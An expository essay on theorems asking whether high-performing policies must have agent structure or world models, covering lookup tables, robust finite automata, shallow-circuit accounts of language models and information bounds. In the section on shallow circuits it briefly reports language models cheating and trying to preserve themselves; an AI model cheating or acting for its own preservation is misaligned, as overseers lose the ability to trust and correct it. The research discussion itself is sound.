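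The policy sees only the observation, but its score depends on the underlying states. Altair takes a class of environments, ENV, and a class of policies, POL, and runs every policy π in every environment for *t* steps. Each policy gets a single number, perf(π, *t*), for how well it did across all the environments. Expected utility is the natural choice of score, though he suspects that a mere ranking of states might do. He then keeps only the policies that score well and have a short description:

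POL(*t*, *r*, *n*) = {π in POL : perf(π, *t*) ≥ *r* and len(π) ≤ *n*}

Here *r* is the lowest acceptable score, len(π) is the length of the policy's description, and *n* is the greatest length allowed. The function struct(π) measures agent structure on a scale from 0, perhaps for a lookup table, to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair expects the surviving policies to have more agent structure as *t* and *r* rise and *n* falls. Over longer runs, agents should outscore rules of thumb, and a tighter length limit removes lookup tables and policies that succeed by luck.

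Two of these quantities can't change without limit. If *n* is too small, no policy performs well, so *n* must be at least the length of some ideal agent. And only 2ᵗ different action sequences are possible in *t* steps, so if *r* keeps rising while *t* stays fixed, eventually no policy passes. Altair therefore replaces *r* with δ, the gap between a policy's score and the ideal score. He wants a function ε such that every surviving policy satisfies

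struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*).

If ε were 0.1, every survivor would have at least 0.9 of the structure of an ideal agent. Setting ε to 1 always works and guarantees nothing, so the hope is that for every allowed *n*,

ε(*t*, δ, *n*) → 0 as *t* → ∞ and δ → 0.

(Altair's formula has δ going to infinity. This seems to be a mistake carried over from *r*, since a gap from the ideal should shrink.) A result like this would let someone calculate the minimum agent structure a machine-learning model could have from its size, running time and score. Altair also hopes to replace the informal "counting arguments" that AI safety researchers use to estimate whether training is more likely to produce a dangerous or a harmless kind of model.

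This is a template for a theorem, not yet a conjecture that could be true or false, because nobody has defined the key objects. Altair specifies only the kinds of input and output for perf, len and struct, and he leaves both classes open. Struct is the hardest to define, because a convenient definition would make the theorem trivial. One suggestion is to pick a program that is clearly an agent and measure how long a program must be to convert a given policy into it. That measure is precise, but it might give a low score to a good agent of a different design.

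### Why lookup tables are the main difficulty

For any finite running time, a lookup table can copy any policy by listing what it does after each possible sequence of observations. A table that copied an excellent agent would get the same score without any agent structure, so performance alone can't prove that a policy has agent structure.

But tables are very long, because they need a row for every possible history of observations. With one-bit observations, a table covering 20 steps needs about two million rows. Each further step roughly doubles that number, while a program that works out its actions stays the same length. A limit on length therefore rules out tables once the running time is long enough.

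Harwood calculated how short a table can be in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He lets the table store its inputs and outputs in compressed form. If it has *m* entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry *i* occurs *n*ᵢ times, then the best code uses log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ) bits for that entry. The table therefore takes up at least

*L* = Σ *n*ᵢ log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ) bits.

Suppose a black box contains a million-bit program and seems to add a thousand zeros to any string it receives. A lookup table with *m* different entries needs *m* log₂ *m* bits, which reaches a million at about 63,000 entries. Inputs and outputs both count as entries, so once the box has given the right answer for about 31,500 different inputs, it can't be a lookup table, though it might still be computing some other function that agrees on those inputs. The exact bound depends on Harwood's requirement that a table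 store its inputs. A table that lists only outputs, in a fixed order, can be shorter, but it still doubles in size with every time step.

Readers objected that there is a spectrum between tables and calculation. A program can do a short calculation first, such as keeping only the last digit of a number, and then look up the result in a small table. Harwood replied that such a program has captured something about the function, so he is happy to say that it computes the function. Another reader said that which algorithm a program uses matters much more than whether it is a table, and that almost all real programs are a mixture. That seems right about how much remains to be done, since a program that isn't a table could still be almost anything. Harwood calls his result a very weak selection theorem.

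Altair's other way to exclude tables is to require robustness. A finite table has no rows for situations its maker didn't foresee, so it may do badly in a larger class of environments, whereas an agent may be able to generalize.

Neither filter helps if the environments are too alike. Suppose they are all mazes without loops, and the score depends only on whether the policy eventually reaches the end. A policy that keeps to the left wall solves all of them. It is short, works in mazes of any size, and has no world model or plan. The environments must vary enough that no such simple rule works in all of them.

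### Cross's theorem on robust policies

Cross turned the idea about robustness into a theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* (2026), with a set-up inspired partly by work of Richens and colleagues on general agents. It uses a sequence of ever-larger finite environments E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, each of which contains all the states and transitions of the one before. The chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and the action. Each environment has a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of the smaller environments. A policy's performance in Eₙ is

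perfₙ(π) = Σ P(π achieves *g* when it starts in *s*),

where the sum runs over all starting states *s* and goals *g* in Eₙ. The policy's robustness is how fast this number grows with *n*.

For example, suppose Eₙ has 100*n* combinations of starting state and goal. A table that handles 5,000 of them perfectly and fails at all the others reaches a performance of 5,000 at E₅₀ and stays there. A policy that succeeds half the time has a performance of 50*n*, so it is behind at E₅₀, catches up at E₁₀₀, and is ahead after that.

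Cross assumes that each policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads the goal, the starting state and the history as a string of symbols, moving between its internal states as it reads. It then outputs the action attached to the internal state where it stops. A lookup table policy gives listed actions for a finite set of inputs and a single default action for all other inputs.

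The proof uses the fact that a lookup table can list only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal. For all other combinations, the table takes its default action at every step, so it does exactly as well as a policy that always takes that action. Its performance can therefore exceed that constant policy's by at most a fixed amount, however large the environments become. So if a policy's performance grows faster than that of every constant-action policy, it can't be a lookup table.

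Such a policy must also give at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. Otherwise only one action would have infinitely many inputs, and the policy could be written as that default action plus a list of exceptions. A machine with finitely many states can give the same action for infinitely many inputs only if some of those inputs take it through the same state more than once, so there must be a cycle on the way to each of the two actions. Cross concludes that the automaton contains at least two such cycles. This can overcount, because a machine that alternates between two states with different actions has only one cycle. The automaton must have either two cycles or one cycle that passes through states with different actions.

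This is a step from behaviour to structure, because the cycles mean that the policy responds to a pattern that many inputs share instead of treating every input separately. But a policy can have cycles with very little structure. One of Cross's examples is a two-state machine that takes one action if the last symbol was 0 and another if it was 1. Each state loops back to itself while the same symbol repeats, so the machine has the required cycles, but it only reacts and never plans. If the last symbol always showed which action the goal called for, this machine would achieve every goal in every environment. As with the mazes, requiring better performance cannot guarantee more structure unless the environments are harder.

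Cross says that the feature falls far short of what would make a policy an agent. The theorem also describes only the limit, so it can't be used to work out how large an environment must be before a given table falls behind. Wentworth had also ruled out frameworks in which the environment has no hidden state, and the environments here have none. Cross reports that similar results hold for a fixed environment with ever more goals, and for automata with an unlimited memory stack. The more important extension would be to find assumptions about the environments under which a robust policy needs something that works like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

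### Language models as collections of shallow rules

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, responds to Garrabrant and Altair. In 2019 its author would have expected AI systems as capable as those of early 2026 to pursue their goals ruthlessly and be almost uncontrollable, but the actual systems didn't seem to behave that way. The author proposes that a language model is a vast collection of shallow circuits, procedures with only a few steps in sequence, that overlap in the same network and can use each other's outputs. As evidence, the author notes that models often tried one strategy after another and less often used the details of a failure to devise a new one. When models cheated or tried to preserve themselves, it looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

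No language model could be a plain lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 10¹³ bits. But a length limit doesn't exclude a table of short procedures, which is the kind of mixture Harwood's readers brought up, so such a table is a more serious challenge to the agent structure problem than Blockhead.

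*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a testable version of a related view. On this theory, a model succeeds at tasks that are sufficiently similar to ones it was trained on and fails at all others. The rarity of a task should then predict success better for models than for people. The classic example is "chmess", chess with altered rules. Success on previously unsolved problems counts against the theory, unless "sufficiently similar" is loose enough to include them.

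Several commenters on the shallow-circuits post accepted its description but disputed the author's inference from it. The author had argued that a model's written reasoning passes through a bottleneck, because each step adds only one token, which carries about ten bits. David Mannheim replied that people also have a small short-term memory and mostly use shallow heuristics, and that these limits don't stop them. Others pointed out that a model can also use its internal results from earlier tokens, which hold far more than ten bits. The most damaging reply was that shallow circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into almost any program. If so, knowing that the parts are shallow helps little in judging whether the whole system plans. The author conceded that long chains of reasoning might make the theory moot, and leaned 55 to 45 toward the view that language models are agents.

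Altair writes that a policy with robustly high performance and no agent structure at all would be just as exciting as a proof, because either result would make him less confused about agents. The post on shallow circuits doesn't provide such a disproof. It relies on one person's impressions of models that much more capable ones have since replaced, and nobody can yet measure how much agent structure a model has. Its author also wonders whether the training process does all the optimizing, in which case the agent-like part might be in the model's causal history, as Garrabrant's conjecture allows.

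One commenter expects evolution to favour general abilities that are repeatedly useful, because it makes random changes and keeps those that help over a whole lifetime. Gradient descent makes whatever small adjustments improve the results on individual training examples, which may favour narrow fixes. This matters for selection theorems in general because the two processes could pick very different policies from the same set of good performers. Altair's hoped-for limit would cover both, since it applies to *every* policy that passes the filter. But Wentworth claims only that a successful system *very probably* has agent structure, and to prove that about AI, researchers would also need to know which policies training tends to find.

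## How much a successful policy must know about its environment

Dovetail's work now centres on one part of agent structure, the world model. In two papers posted in February 2026, Dovetail members study how much a policy's success reveals about its environment. One probable reason for this focus is that information has a standard measure and planning does not yet have one.

That measure is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For an environment X and an action A, it is

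I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | A) is the average entropy that remains once you know A. Suppose a computer picks a random string of five bits. A player who can see only the first two copies them and types ones for the rest. If you know about this habit and see the player type 10111, you learn that the computer's string starts with 10. Your uncertainty falls from five bits to three, so the mutual information is two bits.

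If you know that a mouse always finds the cheese and you see that it opens only yellow boxes, you can infer where the cheese is. The mouse's behaviour then contains an implicit world model, meaning one that you can recover from what the mouse does. The mouse may or may not also have an internal model, meaning something in its head that it uses to predict where cheese will be.

### Regulators and blind policies

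The good regulator theorem is an early attempt to prove that success requires a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that sees the state of a system and acts to make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. They prove that if the regulator does this optimally and without needless randomness, it always takes the same action in the same state. This doesn't justify their title, because a regulator that copies its input, or even one that always takes the same action, can meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the whole system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, removed that assumption for regulators that maximize expected utility. He also proved a different theorem, described at the end of this section, under which a regulator must store a model. Harwood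 (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, covered regulators that minimize entropy with only a partial view of the system. Such a regulator takes different actions after two observations only if those observations imply different probabilities for the system's state. Harwood stresses that his result is about behaviour and implies nothing about internal structure.

These theorems describe only perfect regulators. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, published by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd in 2004, also applies to imperfect ones. Let X be the initial state, A the action and Y the state that results. Call a policy blind if its action is independent of X. Then

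H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A),

where ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove, whatever the starting distribution. Each bit that a policy removes beyond this limit therefore requires at least one bit of mutual information with the environment.

In the simplest case, X is a fair random bit and the policy can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind policy can't reduce the entropy, because the result is still 0 or 1 with equal probability. A policy that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so the result is always 0 and one bit of entropy is removed. The mutual information between X and the action is also one bit, because the action reveals X exactly, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

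The theorem is much weaker when a blind policy can make the outcome predictable in some useless way. For example, going out dressed for the weather requires knowing the weather, but staying at home gives a perfectly predictable outcome without looking outside. The blind limit is then as high as it can be, so the theorem doesn't show that someone who went out dressed for the weather knew anything about it.

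Wentworth had asked a closely related question, whether observing one more bit allows at most one more bit of optimization. He measured optimization by how much you could learn about a randomly assigned goal from the outcome the system brings about. One bit of observation allows one bit of optimization in the flipped-bit example, but in general it can allow far more. Suppose a system can set a million bits however it likes, but only after entering a random 50-bit password. If it has to guess the password, it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. If it observes the password, it controls all million. The Touchette–Lloyd inequality limits the extra entropy reduction, not the extra control, to one bit per observed bit. It still holds here because the outcome is also very predictable when the lock stays shut, so a blind policy already removes almost all the entropy.

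### The information in an optimal policy

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) replaces entropy reduction with the standard reinforcement learning goal of collecting reward over time. The environment has *n* states, and the policy can take any of *m* actions in each. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The policy sees the exact state, has no memory, and always takes the same action in the same state. A policy is therefore a list of *n* actions, one for each state, and there are *m*ⁿ possible policies. Each state has a reward, and at least two states have different rewards. The optimal policy collects the most reward on average.

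Suppose you know nothing about the transition probabilities, and someone then tells you which policy is optimal. The paper represents your initial ignorance as a uniform distribution over all possible environments. Harwood and colleagues prove two facts to calculate how much you have learned.

In almost every environment, two different policies earn different total rewards. The difference between their rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can build an environment where the rewards differ. In that environment, one policy's action in a state where the two policies disagree leads straight to the state with the highest reward, and every other action in the environment leads to a random state. So almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy.

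The other fact is that every policy is optimal in the same volume of environments. Given any two policies and an environment where the first is optimal, we can swap the effects of their two actions in each state where they act differently. The second policy then produces the behaviour that the first produced before the swap. Swapping only relabels the actions, so the best achievable behaviour stays the same and the second policy is optimal. The swap matches environments one to one without changing volumes, so both policies are optimal in the same volume of environments.

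The policies therefore divide the space of environments into *m*ⁿ equal parts, and learning which policy is optimal tells you which part you are in. This gives exactly

I(environment; optimal policy) = log₂(*m*ⁿ) = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, each optimal in an eighth of the environments, so the optimal policy conveys 3 bits about the environment. To describe the environment in full, you need the probabilities of the three possible next states for each of the six combinations of state and action. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough for each combination. That makes 12 real numbers, or *nm*(*n* − 1) for *n* states and *m* actions. Specifying even one real number exactly can take infinitely many bits, so 3 bits is a very partial model.

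The result holds for every reward function that isn't constant, whether the policy maximizes total reward over a fixed number of steps, a sum that discounts later rewards, or the long-run average. (If only one step counts, every state must be a possible starting point.) Writing down one of the *m*ⁿ possible policies also takes *n* log₂ *m* bits, so no policy of this type could carry more information. The optimal policy therefore carries as much information about the environment as it can, and you couldn't have guessed any of its entries in advance.

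It also means that a lookup table satisfies the theorem, because the policy is itself a table with one row per state, and the theorem counts the bits in that table. Harwood and colleagues say that they make no claim about what form an internal world model takes. The February version was titled *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. The July title refers to mutual information instead, which better describes what they prove.

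The most serious of the other strict assumptions is exact optimality, since no trained system has it. The paper leaves open how much information a policy must carry if it falls short of the optimum by some δ. It also leaves memory, random policies and partial observation to future work. The uniform distribution isn't essential, because the result holds for any distribution that treats the actions symmetrically. But if you already expected one action to be better than another, you would learn less from finding that the optimal policy uses it.

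### Questioning a general agent

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover far more from a policy but also assume far more about it. They use the same kind of environment and also require every state to be reachable from every other. Their agent takes a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth *d*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

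Their method is to make the agent bet. Suppose you want to know *p*, the probability that a certain action in state *s* leads to state *s*′. You give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

- Start with a signal L, then try the action 50 times and reach *s*′ at most *k* times.
- Start with a signal R, then try the action 50 times and reach *s*′ more than *k* times.

You ask this for each *k* and look only at the agent's first move, so you don't need to watch it make the 50 attempts. A good agent bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is small and on "at most *k*" when *k* is large. If it changes its bet at around 25, *p* must be near 0.5.

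For an agent that doesn't randomize, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of *p* is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. With *p* = 0.5 and a 10% shortfall from optimal, the bound on the error is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. This bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent with a large shortfall. Rare transitions are an exception in practice, since an error of a few percentage points is many times larger than the probability of an event that has a 0.001 chance of happening.

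An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it is optimal, its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability. This is compatible with the *n* log₂ *m* result, even though that result can hold for a single step. Learning that one action is better than another gives information about the environment without fixing the probability of any particular transition.

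They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. In general, describing an environment of this size takes 1,900 numbers, whereas the optimal policy for a single reward function would carry only about 46 bits of information about it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a bound that requires only good average performance over a set of bets and also covers agents that randomize.

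Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the other February paper from Dovetail, also covers random policies. If *N* is the number of attempts, so that the depth is 2*N* + 1, and *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), then the error is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*)*L* / *N* ) + 2*L*/(3*N*) + 1/*N*.

In the same case as before, *N* is 50 and *L* is about 0.81. The three terms are 0.090, 0.011 and 0.020, and they sum to about 0.12.

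Cifuentes takes the larger bound as a sign that an agent can partly avoid understanding its world by making random choices, much as some randomized algorithms need less mathematics than deterministic ones. Comparing 0.12 with 0.075 doesn't establish this, since both are upper limits and come from different inequalities. A clearer difference is that the new theorem requires a shortfall below 50%. An agent that flips a coin for its first move always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing can be learned from its bets.

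Oddly, the theorem's extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts. It only has to get the opening bet right. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

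This example shows how much the result depends on the choice of goals. An agent that always bets correctly about *p* must have information about *p*, whatever its senses are like. Harwood and colleagues similarly object that the original theorem's goals are unnatural, and note that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues partly answer this kind of objection by pointing out that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that many other sets would probably work.

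Cifuentes also proves a version for a narrower class of goals, each offering just two alternatives, such as reaching *s*′ *r* times in a row or missing it *N* times in a row. For agents that don't randomize, the error then shrinks in proportion to (log *N*)/*N* instead of 1/√*N*. For a perfectly optimal agent at depth 101, the bound in the proof is 2 ln(51)/50, or about 0.16, compared with 0.07 from the original theorem, and it becomes the tighter of the two only at a depth of roughly 1,400. The narrower class has far fewer goals, but many of them are almost impossible to achieve. If *p* is 0.5, the chance of missing 50 times in a row is less than one in 10¹⁵, and the agent must still choose well between options like that.

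*World Models in Pieces* (2026) questions whether any agent could be this general, proving that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all goals in a complex environment. It also offers a way to certify an agent's implied model one transition at a time.

### Implicit and internal models

The main objection to reading these results as theorems about agent structure is that information you can recover from a policy need not be stored or used as a model inside it. Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that they have shown a world model "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use" (in planning, for example), and that they can't make deeper claims about what the agent knows.

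An agent's choices can reveal accurate transition probabilities without the agent ever using them to plan. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals with 50 attempts, a table of about 100,000 yes-or-no entries could list the right opening bet for every combination and every *k*. An agent that looked up its bet and then moved at random would be optimal on all the goals that the recovery method uses, so the method would recover accurate probabilities from its bets. However, the theorem formally assumes that the agent succeeds at *every* goal of depth 101. No table of a practical size would be enough for that, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. That makes a more general mechanism likely, but none of these papers proves that the agent must have one.

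We can still infer something about a policy's internals from its behaviour. Its actions come from its mechanism, so the mechanism must contain at least as much information about the environment as the actions do. The *n* log₂ *m* bits must therefore be somewhere in the system, but we can't tell from their number whether they form something the system can query or are scattered across thousands of separate rules.

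Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closer to describing an internal model because it is about what a regulator keeps in memory. The regulator first receives some data about a system and stores a summary. Later it receives more information, which determines its task, and it must act using only the summary and this new information. Wentworth assumes that it acts optimally and that the summary is as small as optimal action allows. He also assumes that the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Then the summary must be equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. The regulator doesn't know which task is coming, so it has to keep everything that could matter, and the smallest such summary leaves out everything else.

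This theorem is about something inside the system, but it relies on the strong assumption that the system is under pressure to store as little as possible. A neural network with memory to spare could keep the raw data and work out an answer when the task arrives. "Equivalent" also allows any encoding, however scrambled, and the theorem doesn't require the system to contain a planner. In his theorems on partial observation, Nayebi drops the assumption of minimal memory and proves a weaker result, that a successful agent's memory must distinguish between histories that call for clearly different bets. He notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test.

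Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent might learn an accurate model and then plan badly with it. Its choices would then reveal less than it had learned, and researchers who examined its internal activations might find a model that they could never have recovered from its behaviour.
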